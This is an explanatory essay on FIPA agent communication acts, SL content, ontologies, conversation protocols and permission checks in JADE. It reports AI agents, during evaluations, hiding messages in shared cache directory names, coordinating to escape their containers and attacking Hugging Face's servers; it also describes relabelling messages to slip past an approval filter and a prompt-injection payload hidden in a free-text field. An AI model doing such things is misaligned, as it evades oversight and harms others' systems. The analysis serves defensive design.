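In its proposal, Ben's agent said that it would intend to move the review if Ana's agent intended the move. By accepting, Ana's agent reports that it does intend the move. If both agents are sincere, then Ben's agent intends to move the review.

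An agent can attach a condition when it accepts a proposal or agrees to a request. FIPA suggests that an agent might accept an offer to hold a meeting "anytime on Tuesday" on the condition that it starts at 11:00. In its example for `agree`, a robot agrees to deliver a box but gives the job low priority. An agent can also agree to act only after it hears further from the other party, which lets a manager decide when a contractor should start.

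Ana's agent would turn down the offer with `reject-proposal`. This is an `inform` that Ana's agent does not intend Ben's agent to move the review on those terms, together with a reason. The formula requires only that Ana's agent believe the reason is true. FIPA says receivers should take the reason as the cause of the rejection, but it found causation too hard to express in the logic.

### Refuse

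Refusing a request is more complicated than rejecting an offer, because it takes two acts in sequence:

```
<i, refuse(j, a, φ)> ≡
  <i, disconfirm(j, Feasible(a))> ;
  <i, inform(j, φ ∧ ¬Done(a) ∧ ¬Iᵢ Done(a))>
  where a = <i, act>
```

The sender tells the receiver that the action is not feasible. It then informs the receiver that the action has not been done, that the sender does not intend to do it, and that the reason, φ, is true.

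The `disconfirm` is a problem for an agent that could act but would rather not. Ben's agent may be able to move the review to 11:00 but prefer to keep that hour clear for Ben. An agent can properly send a `disconfirm` only if it believes the proposition is false, so Ben's agent can't properly refuse unless it believes the move is impossible.

FIPA's own examples use the idea of feasibility loosely. They include an agent that doesn't know what another has asked it for, one that has received a request from an agent with "insufficient privilege", and one that won't book a flight from London to Munich because the customer's account doesn't have enough money. In the last two cases, the software might well be able to carry out the action, but permission or payment is missing. FIPA allows an agent to refuse when it cannot meet all the preconditions of an action, "both implicit and explicit", so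 a developer could perhaps count willingness as an implicit precondition.

That reading fits badly with the formulas, which separate feasibility from intention. The definition of `refuse` has one clause for feasibility and another for the lack of intention, and `failure` likewise lists the feasibility of the action separately from the sender's earlier intention to do it. Yet FIPA clearly wanted unwilling agents to use `refuse`. In the entry for `inform-if`, it tells an agent to send a `refuse` if it is unwilling to let another agent know what it believes.

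Human speakers have separate ways of refusing a proposal, denying a precondition of the action and pointing out a bad consequence. *Inferring Acceptance and Rejection in Dialogue by Default Rules of Inference* distinguishes the three. One speaker answers a suggestion to put 15 thousand into a two-and-a-half-year certificate with "Gee. Not at my age." This refuses the suggestion without claiming that the investment is impossible.

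The definition also requires Ben's agent to believe that Ana's agent thinks the move is feasible, or at least likely to be. A request doesn't establish this, because Ana's agent may have no idea whether Ben's agent can make the move. The request does show that Ana's agent intends the move and so hasn't given it up as unachievable.

An honest but unwilling agent could send only the second half, as an `inform` that it doesn't intend to act, but Ana's agent may be waiting for a message labelled `refuse`. Some developers have kept the label without the definition. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014), for example, borrows the names `query_ref`, `refuse` and `inform` from FIPA but explicitly leaves out the mental preconditions and effects. Its information service follows a much simpler rule, answering a question with `inform` if it has the information and with `refuse` if it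 doesn't.

### Delayed and forwarded requests

Ana's agent may want something done later. It could ask Ben's agent to cancel the review as soon as Ana's train is delayed, using `request-when`:

```
<i, request-when(j, a, φ)> ≡
  <i, inform(j, (∃e') Done(e') ∧ Unique(e') ∧
      Iᵢ Done(a, (∃e) Enables(e, Bⱼφ) ∧
                 Has-never-held-since(e', Bⱼφ)))>
  where a = <j, act>
```

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and e and e' are events. `Enables` means that an event has turned something from false to true. Here the event makes Bⱼφ true, meaning that the receiver comes to believe the condition holds, so a delay that Ben's agent hasn't heard about doesn't trigger the cancellation. The last clause limits the action to the first time this happens after the starting event e'. Ana's agent is therefore informing Ben's agent that it intends Ben's agent to cancel the review when Ben's agent learns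 of the delay.

The rational effect of a plain `request` is that the action gets done. For `request-when`, it is only that the receiver believes the sender intends the action to be done when the condition comes true. FIPA's description adds requirements that are not in the formula. The receiver must either refuse or arrange for the action to happen, and this commitment lasts until the condition comes true, the sender cancels, or the receiver finds that it can no longer honour it.

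`request-whenever` repeats the action every time the condition becomes true again, and `subscribe` applies this to information:

```
<i, request-whenever(j, <j, act>, φ)> ≡
  <i, inform(j, ∀e (Enables(e, Bⱼφ) → Iᵢ Done(<j, act>)))>

<i, subscribe(j, D)> ≡
  <i, request-whenever(j, <j, inform-ref(i, D)>, (∃y) Bⱼ(D = y))>
  where D = Ref x δ(x)
```

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and Ref x δ(x), shortened here to D, stands for whatever fits a description, such as the hours when Ben is free. An agent that subscribes to those hours should receive them once and then again after each change. FIPA corrected this formula in November 2002, but it still doesn't quite produce that behaviour. Its condition is that Ben's agent believes *some* answer to be right. If Ben's agent always knows which hours are free, the condition is true before and after every change to the diary. The formula requires a message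 only when the condition becomes true, so it never requires one.

An agent ends a subscription by sending `cancel`, which is a `disconfirm` of the proposition that the sender intends the action. FIPA recommends this in a footnote but concedes that the formal model of `cancel` might not capture the ending of a subscription. The formula for `cancel` is the same in the 2000 library and the final 2002 one, but the 2000 text describes the act as stopping the other agent from continuing, while the 2002 text says only that the sender has dropped its intention.

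With `proxy`, an agent gets another agent to speak to third parties:

```
<i, proxy(j, Ref x δ(x), <j, cact>, φ)> ≡
  <i, inform(j, Iᵢ((∃y)(Bⱼ(Ref x δ(x) = y) ∧
                       Done(<j, cact(y)>, Bⱼφ))))>
```

Here `cact` is the enclosed message, which can be any communicative act. Ana's agent might inform Ben's agent that it intends Ben's agent to find everyone on the budget committee and send each a request to attend at 11:30. The final φ is a further limit, such as a maximum number of recipients.

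The agent in the middle sends the enclosed message as its own, so it must meet the message's preconditions. If Ana's agent asks Ben's agent to inform the committee that the budget is final, Ben's agent has to believe that the budget is final. FIPA also describes a "weak" form, in which an agent that doesn't believe the message can report only that Ana's agent intends to inform the committee.

With `propagate`, the sender performs the enclosed act towards the receiver, then informs the receiver that it wants the whole `propagate` message sent on to other agents, which can pass it on in turn. FIPA's example limits this to fewer than five hops. Pautret lists these two acts as the only ones missing from the JADE extension, to follow in a later version, so they seem to have been hard to program, or at least not urgent.

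### Definitions and classifications

The definitions form a tree with the four basic acts at its root. For example, `subscribe` leads back to `request-whenever` and from there to `inform`, while `cfp` leads back to `query-ref` and from there to `request`. The tree isn't a classification, because its branches don't all mean the same thing. A `propose` is a kind of `inform`, because it is an `inform` with a particular content. A `refuse` is not a kind of `disconfirm`, because only its first half is a `disconfirm`. An `inform-if` is a choice between two messages, so it isn't a kind of message.

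The tree also does not group messages by what agents use them for. Sadik and Urban's *Ontology in Holonic Cooperative Manufacturing* (2024) does this in a table for a factory where people and robots assemble products together. The table sorts 21 of the acts (`request-whenever` is missing) under six headings: negotiation, requesting information, passing information, performing actions, error handling and message referencing. It puts `accept-proposal` under negotiation and `agree` under performing actions, although their formal definitions differ only in who acts. `subscribe` is also under performing actions, while `request` is under requesting information, which is odd because an agent can use it to ask a robot to pick up a box.

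People who sort the acts by use therefore have to make choices that FIPA's definitions don't settle. In a similar table in Payne's slides, `cancel` appears under two headings.

A classification can also take account of subject matter if someone adds classes for it. *A mechanism for discovering semantic relationships among agent communication protocols* (2024) uses three layers. The first divides communication acts into subclasses such as assertive, directive and commissive. The second holds the acts of FIPA and KQML, and the third holds those of particular applications, such as a message for changing a patient's medicine, which is a subclass of FIPA's `request`, and one for reporting vital signs, which is a subclass of `inform`. FIPA's tree has no such third layer. Its derived acts differ in how they combine intentions, conditions and other acts, and the action itself remains a variable.

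### Requests under other labels

This matters to anyone who wants to control what agents ask of each other. Suppose Ben's company installs a filter that holds every message labelled `request` until a person has approved it. The following messages would all get through:

| Message to Ben's agent | What Ben's agent may do |
|---|---|
| `request-when`: cancel the review once Ana's train is delayed | Cancel the review |
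| `subscribe`: the hours when Ben is free | Keep sending details from Ben's diary |
| `proxy`: ask the committee to attend at 11:30 | Send requests to the whole committee |
| `accept-proposal`: move the review to 11:30 | Move the review |

All four are formally `inform` acts. The company might try to improve the filter by also stopping every act that FIPA derived from `request`. The filter would then stop `query-if`, `query-ref` and `cfp`, which agents use to ask for information or terms, but it would still miss everything in the table.

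Ben's agent learns much the same thing from either message. From a `request`, it may conclude that the sender intends it to act. From an `accept-proposal`, it may conclude that the sender *believes* that the sender has this intention. But agents in FIPA's logic are never wrong about their own intentions, so the sender does intend it to act. The only difference is the condition φ, which can be trivially true.

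The company could add these labels to its list by hand, along with `request-whenever` and `propagate`. Even then, Ana's agent could send a plain `inform` with the content "I intend you to move the review", which is what `accept-proposal` abbreviates. To catch this, the filter would have to stop every `inform` or look at the content. The agents that Pautret describes already examine content in a similar way, working out the formal meaning of each incoming message before deciding how to react. They can do this only if they can read the language the content is written in.

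## What the rest of the message adds: the action, the vocabulary and the order of replies

To find out what Ana's agent wants done, Ben's agent has to read the content of the message. In the request to move the budget review, the content is an expression in SL (short for Semantic Language), which FIPA designed for this purpose:

```
((action (agent-identifier :name ben-agent)
   (move-meeting budget-review "10:00" "11:00")))
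```

### How an agent reads the content

SL content can hold a proposition, an action, or a description of an object, such as "the hours when Ben is free". Here the word `action` comes first, followed by the agent that is to act and then by what it is to do. Ben's agent can work through the expression like this:

1. It reads the `language` field, finds `fipa-sl` and passes the content to its SL parser.
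2. The parser finds the word `action`. This fits the performative, since a `request` needs an action as its content.
3. It compares the actor with its own name, because a request is supposed to be for something the receiver will do.
4. It splits the inner expression into the name of the action, `move-meeting`, and three arguments.
5. It looks up `move-meeting` in the code that its programmer wrote for the `office-calendar` ontology, to find out which routine to run and what the arguments stand for.

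The first four steps need only the grammar of SL. A parser without the calendar vocabulary could still determine that some agent wants `ben-agent` to do something called `move-meeting`, but not that the first time is the old one and the second the new one. SL also allows named arguments, such as `:state active`, which are easier for a person to read, but a program still needs definitions of the names.

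Programmers who use JADE, the Java platform for agents, don't have to write the parser themselves. *JADE Programmer's Guide* (Bellifemine, Caire and colleagues, 2010) describes a ready-made component for SL and a class called `Action`, which stores the actor and the action separately. JADE does not itself use FIPA's formal definitions, so it leaves the check in step 2 to extensions like Pautret's, which prevents an agent from sending an `inform` whose content is an action.

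FIPA defined three smaller versions of SL for agents that don't need the full logic. The smallest, SL0, can express an action, its completion, its result and simple statements, but it has no symbols for belief or intention. An agent restricted to SL0 therefore has no standard way to write "I intend you to move the review" inside a plain `inform`, which closes one of the gaps in the filter that Ben's company installed. The agent could still send an `accept-proposal`, though, because that label itself supplies the intention.

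SL is only one option. FIPA (2001) also lists specifications for CCL, a language for problems with constraints, for KIF, the older language for exchanging knowledge, and for RDF, a web standard for describing things. Agents may use other languages too, and FIPA does so in its own act library. Most of the examples there are in SL, but an `inform` about rain has the Prolog content `weather (today, raining)`, and a `request` to open a file contains a line of Visual Basic:

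```
open "db.txt" for input
```

This line doesn't name an actor, so the receiver has to assume the request is addressed to itself. It also has no word like `action` to mark where the action's name begins. A company that wanted to inspect the content of every message would therefore need a parser for each language its agents accept, or would have to limit them to one language.

### What the ontology field can and cannot do

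Once Ben's agent has found the word `move-meeting`, it needs the `ontology` field to tell which vocabulary the word comes from. The field contains only a name, `office-calendar`. The name is useful only if both agents already have the same vocabulary under that name and their programmers understood it the same way.

In an experimental version of its *Agent Management Specification*, FIPA (2001) uses tables to set out the vocabulary of its ontology for managing agents. According to the entry for `quit`, for example, the word means that an agent is to stop running on a platform, all agents must support it, and it takes one argument, an agent's identifier. A programmer who has read the entry can write the routine, but an agent that receives `quit` without this information can't tell what the word means.

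In *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), Fleming, Pandey and colleagues at Cisco argue that FIPA's language failed in practice for two reasons. One is that FIPA gave agents no way to negotiate or align their vocabularies if they did not already share one, so the ontology field was "merely a label". The other is the overhead of formal ontologies, for which they give KIF and SL as examples. These are poor examples because both are content languages rather than ontologies, but the complaint about overhead may still be fair.

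The criticism of the label is mostly right, though each FIPA platform does have a directory where agents can list the ontologies they know. Ana's agent could search it for agents that list `office-calendar`, but the search compares names, so it would miss an agent that used the same vocabulary under another name. FIPA also drafted an optional service to translate between ontologies and help two agents find a shared one, but it never got beyond experimental status.

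Fleming and colleagues think newer protocols have the same weakness. In their example, a travel agent program sends a booking program a message labelled `REQUEST`, with the task `book_flight` and the text "I need a flight to New York for next Tuesday." The message doesn't specify which of three airports to use, so the booking program can guess, ask, or give up. If both programs run on language models, every round of questions requires another run of the model, and the outcome may differ each time.

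Their remedy is to split communication into two layers. One handles the form of messages, including the performatives and the order of replies. The other, the Agent Semantic Negotiation Layer, fixes what the content means before work begins. It starts with an exchange of three messages:

1. The first agent lists the vocabularies it supports, each with a version number, such as version 2.1 of a travel vocabulary.
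2. The second agent picks one that it also supports and says where to find the official definition.
3. The first agent confirms the choice, and from then on both agents check all content against that definition.

Suppose they settle on the travel vocabulary. It defines booking a flight as a task with three required parameters: an origin code, a destination code and a date. The first agent's negotiation layer fills in Los Angeles and the date, but "New York" could stand for more than one code. The layer sends a query about that parameter instead of passing on the vague text, and gets back JFK, LGA and EWR. It can also reject terms that the vocabulary doesn't contain. In a supply-chain conversation, for example, a field for the sender's mood would fail the check even though the message was well formed.

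This improves on a bare name because the agents find out at the start whether they share a vocabulary, and which version. But most of the "negotiation" is choosing from lists that both agents brought with them. If the lists have nothing in common, somebody still has to write a vocabulary and persuade others to adopt it, which FIPA's users found hard. Fleming and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest starting with pilots in single industries. An agent also can't tell from a list of three airports which one the traveller would prefer.

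Checking a message against a definition also gives only limited protection. One field in the supply-chain vocabulary holds free text about how an agent would change its order. Any text is valid there, so an attacker could enter a sensible change followed by an instruction to send out the full inventory list, and the message would pass. Fleming and colleagues regard detecting such text as an unsolved problem. They propose concentrating on which agents may use which concepts, and on limits such as rejecting large payments from senders without a special credential. Their 2025 paper reports no test of the design and recommends a prototype as one of the next steps.

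### The order of replies to a request

Ben's agent can tell from the `protocol` field which replies Ana's agent is prepared for. In her request, the field's value is `fipa-request`, the name of FIPA's simplest rule for conversations. Under this rule, the receiver first decides whether to do what the sender asks. If it sends `refuse`, the conversation is over. If it sends `agree`, it must later send `failure` if the attempt went wrong or `inform` if it succeeded.

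If all goes well, the conversation about the budget review looks like this:

| Step | Sender | Performative | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana's agent | `request` | The action of moving the review from 10:00 to 11:00 |
| 2 | Ben's agent | `agree` | The same action, followed by `true` |
| 3 | Ben's agent | `inform` | `done`, followed by the same action |

The `true` in step 2 means that Ben's agent agrees without conditions; a condition could go in its place. In a `refuse`, the reason would go there. If Ana's agent had asked for information, such as a list of rooms, step 3 would contain the word `result` and the list. Ben's agent may skip step 2 if it can finish the job before a reply is due. Either agent can send `not-understood` during the exchange, and Ana's agent can end it with `cancel`.

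The protocol requires a reply, which the formal definitions of the acts do not. It also helps Ana's agent interpret messages. An `inform` can come at any time and be about anything, but one that replies to an agreed request ends the conversation, so Ana's agent can mark the job as done.

The fixed order of replies limits flexibility. Ben's agent might have a counteroffer of 11:30, but `fipa-request` has no place for a `propose`. Strictly, Ben's agent should refuse the move to 11:00 and then open a new conversation with its offer. If it sends the offer as a direct reply, Ana's agent could answer `not-understood` because the act, though recognized, is out of place at this point. FIPA's management ontology calls this reason `unexpected-act`.

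### The contract net

Agents can bargain using the contract net, a method of dividing up work that Reid Smith published in 1980. The manager, an agent with a job to hand out, invites others to bid and chooses among the offers. FIPA's version adds explicit messages for rejecting bids and reporting the outcome.

Suppose the review does move to 11:30, and Ana's agent wants lunch for twelve people afterwards. It contacts three caterers:

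| Step | Message | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `cfp` to Marlow, Pinter and Quay | Deliver lunch for twelve to Room 4 at 12:30 for less than £150. Reply by 10:00. |
| 2 | `propose` from Marlow | Will deliver for £96 |
| | `propose` from Pinter | Will deliver for £120 |
| | `refuse` from Quay | No deliveries that day |
| 3 | `accept-proposal` to Marlow | Deliver for £96 |
| | `reject-proposal` to Pinter | The price is too high |
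| 4 | `inform` from Marlow | The lunch has arrived |

The `cfp` in step 1 is really three messages, because an action expression in SL names the agent that is to act, so the calls to Marlow and Pinter each have to name their own recipient. The deadline is in the `reply-by` field, and Ana's agent rejects any bid that comes in after it. If Marlow's van breaks down, the last message is a `failure` instead.

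FIPA makes bids binding. Once Ana's agent accepts, Marlow is committed to delivering the lunch, and the protocol gives it no further chance to refuse. Marlow should therefore check whether it is allowed to do business with Ana before it bids. The formal definition of `propose` is much weaker than this and requires only that the sender be truthful about what it would intend.

A filter that follows conversations can use this order to identify `accept-proposal` as the message that starts the work in a contract net, even though its formal definition makes it a kind of `inform`. The JADE guide lists both `fipa-request` and the contract net among its ready-made protocols, and *Using Predefined Capabilities*, part of the manual for Jadex, another Java platform, describes a similar package. Developers who use one of these don't have to program the order of replies, but they still have to write the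 code that decides whether to agree.

### Where the receiver checks permission

Ben's agent can see who sent a message before it reads the content, so it could reject messages from unknown senders at that stage. But it can't decide whether Ana's agent may move this particular meeting until it knows that Ana's agent is requesting the move. It should therefore check permission after reading the content and before sending the `agree`.

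FIPA's management specification puts it there. The specification is mainly about two agents that every platform must have. The Agent Management System (AMS) is in charge of the platform and keeps a register of its agents, while the Directory Facilitator (DF) keeps the directory of services. When either of them receives a request, it chooses its answer as follows:

1. If it does not understand the communicative act, it replies `not-understood`.
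2. If it does not support the requested action, it replies `refuse`.
3. If it supports the action but the sender has no authority to request it, it replies `refuse`.
4. If the sender has the authority but has specified the action badly, it replies `refuse`.
5. Otherwise it replies `agree`, and sends `failure` if something later prevents it from finishing.

The third check comes before the fourth, so an agent without authority learns that the action exists but not whether it got the arguments right. This order is sensible for security, though FIPA doesn't give that as the reason.

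The specification also defines eight reasons that an agent can put in a `refuse`:

| Reason | When the receiver gives it |
|---|---|
| `unauthorised` | The sender has no authority to request the function. |
| `unsupported-function` | The receiver does not support the function. |
| `missing-argument` | The sender has left out a compulsory argument. |
| `unexpected-argument` | The sender has included an argument that the function does not need. |
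| `unexpected-argument-count` | The number of arguments is wrong. |
| `missing-parameter` | A description in the request lacks a compulsory parameter. |
| `unexpected-parameter` | The receiver does not support one of the parameters. |
| `unrecognised-parameter-value` | The receiver cannot recognise the value of a parameter. |

Only the first of these reasons concerns permission, and the rest concern what the receiver supports or how the sender wrote the request. None of them covers an action that the sender is allowed to request but that would do too much damage in the circumstances. Most of the reasons come with details, such as the name of the missing argument, but `unauthorised` has none, so the sender doesn't learn what authority it lacks or who could grant it.

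All eight belong to the ontology for managing agents. If Ben's agent is to refuse Ana's agent for lack of permission, the `office-calendar` ontology needs its own term for that reason. Otherwise Ana's agent can identify the message as a refusal from its label, but may not be able to interpret the reason.

FIPA illustrates a refusal with a sample conversation. An agent named `dummy` registers with the AMS and the DF, searches the directory for meeting schedulers and finds one called `scheduler-agent`. It then asks the DF to modify the entry for `scheduler-agent`. The DF can modify entries, and the request is well formed, but the entry does not belong to `dummy`. The DF replies with a `refuse` message that repeats the requested action and gives `unauthorised` as the reason.

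`dummy` then tries to remove its own entry, but labels the message `propose` instead of `request`. The DF replies `not-understood` and reports `propose` as an unsupported act. An agent this strict is much easier to guard than Ben's agent, which accepts many kinds of message, because nobody can get the strict agent to act by choosing a different label.

A mistake in the same conversation shows how much depends on reading the content carefully. When `dummy` searches the directory, its request includes a parameter called `min-depth`. FIPA's table for searches has no such parameter, only `max-depth`, which limits how far a search may spread to other directories. By its own rules the DF should refuse with `unexpected-parameter`. Instead it agrees, and its reply has `max-depth` where the request had `min-depth`. This is surely a slip in the example, but a real directory that did the same would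 be agreeing to something the sender had not asked for.

A receiver may discover some problems only after it has sent an `agree`. FIPA lists `already-registered` as a reason for `failure`, not for `refuse`, so an agent that tries to register twice may first receive an `agree` and then a `failure`. But if a receiver has agreed and already begun to act when it discovers that the sender had no authority, it may be too late.

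### Stopping an agent in JADE

The AMS has the most powerful actions on a platform. In FIPA's specification, it can ask any agent to `quit`, and the agent may ignore this like any other request. If the agent does, the AMS can terminate it by force. This power comes from the AMS's control of the platform and not from the label, since the `quit` message is an ordinary `request` and termination doesn't need the agent's cooperation. Other agents can also ask the AMS to terminate an agent.

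JADE follows this design. According to its introductory tutorial, only the AMS can start and kill agents or shut down the platform, and normal agents have to ask it to do so. The tutorial also says that programmers can ignore the formal semantics "in 99% of the cases" and use the acts for their intuitive meaning.

The actions an agent can request are in an ontology that JADE added to FIPA's. JADE's documentation lists `kill-agent`, `kill-container` (a container is a part of the platform that holds agents) and `shutdown-platform`. The same list has `where-is-agent`, which looks up an agent's location, and `show-gui`, which opens a window. A request for a harmless action and a request for a drastic one compare as follows:

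| Part of the message | Finding an agent | Shutting down the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Performative | `request` | `request` |
| Receiver | The AMS | The AMS |
| Content language | SL | SL |
| Ontology | JADE's management ontology | JADE's management ontology |
| Action named in the content | `where-is-agent` | `shutdown-platform` |

Programmers do use the second of these. On the question-and-answer page *Stop a JADE system (Java agents)*, someone wants to stop a platform between software tests. The solution is a few lines of code that create a message with the performative `REQUEST`, address it to the AMS, fill in the language and ontology, and put `ShutdownPlatform` in the content.

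The action expression in this code names the sender as the actor, not the AMS. Taken literally, the message is a request to the AMS for an action that the sender is to perform, which would be improper under FIPA's definition of `request`. If the code works as posted, the AMS must check only the name of the action and ignore the actor, skipping step 3 in the reading of Ben's message.

Whether the AMS should obey is a separate question, which platforms handle differently. The documentation for Jason, a platform with its own agent programming language, warns that any agent can kill any other with a built-in command, "without any consideration on permissions", and leaves it to programmers to use the command responsibly. JADE has an optional security extension, JADE-S. In *Security for a Multi-Agent System based on JADE*, Vila, Schuster and Riera (2007) tried it out in a system for managing university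 classrooms. Every agent has an owner who has logged in, and a file lists what each owner's agents may do. There are separate permissions for killing an agent, a container or the main container, on which the platform depends. JADE-S denies anything the file does not explicitly allow.

These permissions apply to actions rather than to message types, so an owner's agents can be allowed to send requests but not to kill other agents. This works because the designers of JADE-S knew in advance what killing an agent involves. For services offered by other people's agents, the extension has only a permission to send messages to a given agent. Vila and colleagues found this too coarse. In their classrooms, some services were meant for teachers and others for students, but an agent with permission to write to a service agent could ask it for anything. They therefore redesigned the whole system, dividing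 its agents into client agents and trusted system agents whose code outsiders could not alter.

Their example of the problem is the directory. An agent that has permission to message the DF in order to search for a service can also ask it to change or remove entries. JADE-S cannot allow the search while blocking the removal, so the DF itself has to read the content and refuse the request, as it did when `dummy` tried to edit the entry for `scheduler-agent`.

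## Why the label request does not separate a dangerous command from a calendar update

In JADE, an agent uses the label "request" both to look up another agent's location and to shut down the whole platform. Daniel Hardman objects to FIPA's message types in general on these grounds. He points out that, at its top level, FIPA ACL treats asking for a calendar update no differently from asking for a nuclear missile launch.

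Hardman raises this objection in his paper on Syntelos, a proposed classification of the purposes for which people and agents interact. Before setting out his own categories, he checks whether an existing scheme would do. Industry codes can show that a caller works for a software company, but not whether the company wants to sell something, arrange a job interview or collect a debt. Product codes can identify a docking station, but not what anyone wants to do with it. FIPA's acts supply verbs, but Hardman thinks a hierarchy starting with "request" would be no use because the word doesn't narrow the range of possible meanings. He compares it to sorting mail by envelope size instead of by department.

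The top level of a hierarchy of message types matters because people can use it to set broad rules. If a user allows everything in one branch, their agent can apply that rule to every branch below it. But if the top-level branch is `request`, any rule the user sets there covers both a calendar update and a command to launch a missile.

Ben could add branches for scheduling and weapons under `request`, but he would then need the same two branches under `propose`, `request-when`, `proxy` and several other acts, because agents can use any of them for either subject. To forbid everything to do with weapons, he would have to repeat the same rule under each act.

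### Two requests side by side

Here are the two messages in FIPA's format, with made-up names for the agents, actions and vocabularies:

```
(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name ana-agent)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name ben-agent))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name ben-agent)
       (move-meeting budget-review \"10:00\" \"11:00\")))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology office-calendar)

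(request
  :sender (agent-identifier :name command-agent)
  :receiver (set (agent-identifier :name silo-agent))
  :content
    "((action (agent-identifier :name silo-agent)
       (launch-missile missile-7 target-3)))"
  :language fipa-sl
  :ontology launch-control)
```

FIPA's definition of `request` applies to them as follows:

| Part of the definition | Calendar | Missile |
|---|---|---|
| FP(a)[i\j] | Any preconditions of the move that concern the sender's state of mind | Any preconditions of the launch that concern the sender's state of mind |
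| BᵢAgent(j, a) | The sender believes that `ben-agent` is the one to move the meeting. | The sender believes that `silo-agent` is the one to launch the missile. |
| ¬BᵢIⱼDone(a) | The sender does not believe that `ben-agent` already intends the move. | The sender does not believe that `silo-agent` already intends the launch. |
| RE: Done(a) | The meeting has moved. | The missile has launched. |

The two columns have the same form and differ only in the agents and in the action that replaces the variable a. The columns could still differ in substance in the first row, because a programmer could define `launch-missile` so that whoever requests it must believe the head of government has authorised the launch. But this condition would belong to the action, so a receiver would have to read the content to know that it applied.

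FIPA's own entry for `request` supports Hardman's point. Its examples, all in one sentence, are picking up a box, booking a flight and changing a password. An agent that picks up the wrong box can put it down again, but booking the wrong flight may cost money, and changing the wrong password can lock people out of their accounts. FIPA had no reason to separate these cases, because its definition works equally well for all of them.

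Designers still use labels this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives delegating a sub-task as its sample use of `request` for agents built on language models, and that sub-task could be almost anything.

A receiver has other clues besides the label. An agent that can only edit diaries cannot launch a missile, so the name in the `receiver` field may be more informative than the performative. The `ontology` field also differs between the two messages, as does the `sender` field, although *CoordX Types* (2026) points out that neither FIPA's message structure nor the original KQML paper defines how to authenticate a message.

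### A log of 100 messages

A small calculation shows how much the label is worth by itself. Suppose Ben's company examines a log of 100 messages to its agents. The numbers are invented:

| Label | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| `request` | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Any other | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A message picked at random has a 5% chance of being dangerous. That chance rises to 5 in 60, or 8.3%, if the message is labeled `request`, and falls to zero if it has any other label.

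Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question has 1 bit of uncertainty when both answers are equally likely, and none when the answer is certain. If the probability of "yes" is p, the uncertainty is:

```
H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)
```

For the question "Is this message dangerous?", the calculation goes like this:

1. Before anyone looks at the label, the uncertainty is H(5/100), or 0.286 bits.
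2. For a message labelled `request`, it is H(5/60), or 0.414 bits.
3. For a message with any other label, it is 0.
4. The average after looking at the label is 0.6 × 0.414 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.248 bits.
5. The label has therefore removed 0.286 − 0.248 = 0.038 bits, about 13% of the original uncertainty.

The uncertainty about a request is higher than it was before anyone looked at the label, because 8.3% is closer to even odds than 5% is. All of the reduction in uncertainty comes from the 40 other messages, which the company now knows to be harmless.

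If the company asks a person to check every request, that person will find all five dangerous messages and have 40 fewer messages to read. If it blocks every request, it will also stop 55 harmless messages, or 11 for each dangerous one. The label can't help anyone decide which of the 60 requests to check first, because it is the same on all of them.

The 13% figure depends heavily on the assumption that every dangerous message is a request. An agent can also trigger an action with an `accept-proposal`, for example. If one of the five dangerous messages had arrived that way, the label would have removed only about 0.007 bits of uncertainty, or 2%, and a company that blocked all requests would have let that message through.

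The label is also less useful when nearly every message is a request. *How To Do Things With Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) classified 2,000 English prompts from publicly shared ChatGPT conversations. Directives, in Searle's sense, made up 97.7% of the prompts from 2023 and 98.4% of those from 2025. The rest were greetings, thanks and the like.

These messages were written by people to a chatbot, not by agents to each other. The share of directives is also high partly because Šekrst and Karlić used only two top-level categories and counted questions, and text pasted in without any instruction, as directives. Still, if 98 of the 100 messages in the company's log had been requests, including the five dangerous ones, the label would have removed about 0.0015 bits, or half of 1%, of the uncertainty about whether a message was dangerous.

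### Orders, reports and questions

The label "request" rules out a mere report, so Hardman overstates when he says it doesn't narrow the possibilities at all. Without the label, a message about missile 7 could be an order to launch it or news that it has already been launched, and a receiver should react to these very differently.

The type of act can matter even when the words are identical. *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* (2025) gives an example from football. A fan who posts "foul by Smith" may inform or misinform readers but can't cause anyone to record a foul, while a referee who used the same words could. A filter that searched messages for alarming words and ignored the type of act would confuse reports with orders.

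FIPA also has separate labels for questions, `query-if` and `query-ref`. In FIPA's example of a `query-ref`, one agent asks another what services it offers, and the other replies that it can reserve trains, planes and cars. Messages with either label are formally requests, but the labels are much more specific than `request`, because the only action they ask for is an answer. Ben's company could let these messages through and hold everything labelled `request`.

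This would reduce the number of messages to check, but by less than it might seem, because agents can also use `request` to ask questions. FIPA describes asking the receiver to perform another communicative act, such as an `inform`, as an important use of `request`. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), a survey that compares older agent systems with those built on language models, gives an example in which a buyer's agent sends a shop's agent a `request` for the price of an item. The label would have been the same if the buyer's agent had wanted to order the item.

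Questions can also be dangerous. An agent can use a `query-ref` to ask for a password as easily as for a train time, and the answer may do more harm than many actions. Even the hours when Ben is out of the office could help a burglar. A company that lets all questions through therefore has to make sure its agents check what they reveal.

Researchers who study conversations between agents often make the same distinction. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) analyses messages between language-model agents using DAMSL, a dialogue annotation scheme with separate tags for requests for information and requests for action.

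Their paper also describes an incident in which a message's type would have been little help in predicting what it led to. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated during evaluations found that they could leave messages for each other in the directory names of a shared cache. They used these messages to ask for help with their tasks, which is a very ordinary kind of request. Roughly 1,200 agents went on to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. Some of them worked together to find a way out of their containers, and about 700 took part in an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

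### Leaving the action to the content

FIPA's defenders can reply to Hardman that nobody meant the label to sort messages by their aim. FIPA's message standard leaves the object of the action to the content, so on this view `request` need not mention missiles, just as a verb need not contain its object. The standard also warns developers that it is "an extremely ambitious undertaking" to use the language without an interaction protocol and rely on the definitions of the acts alone to control how agents produce and interpret messages.

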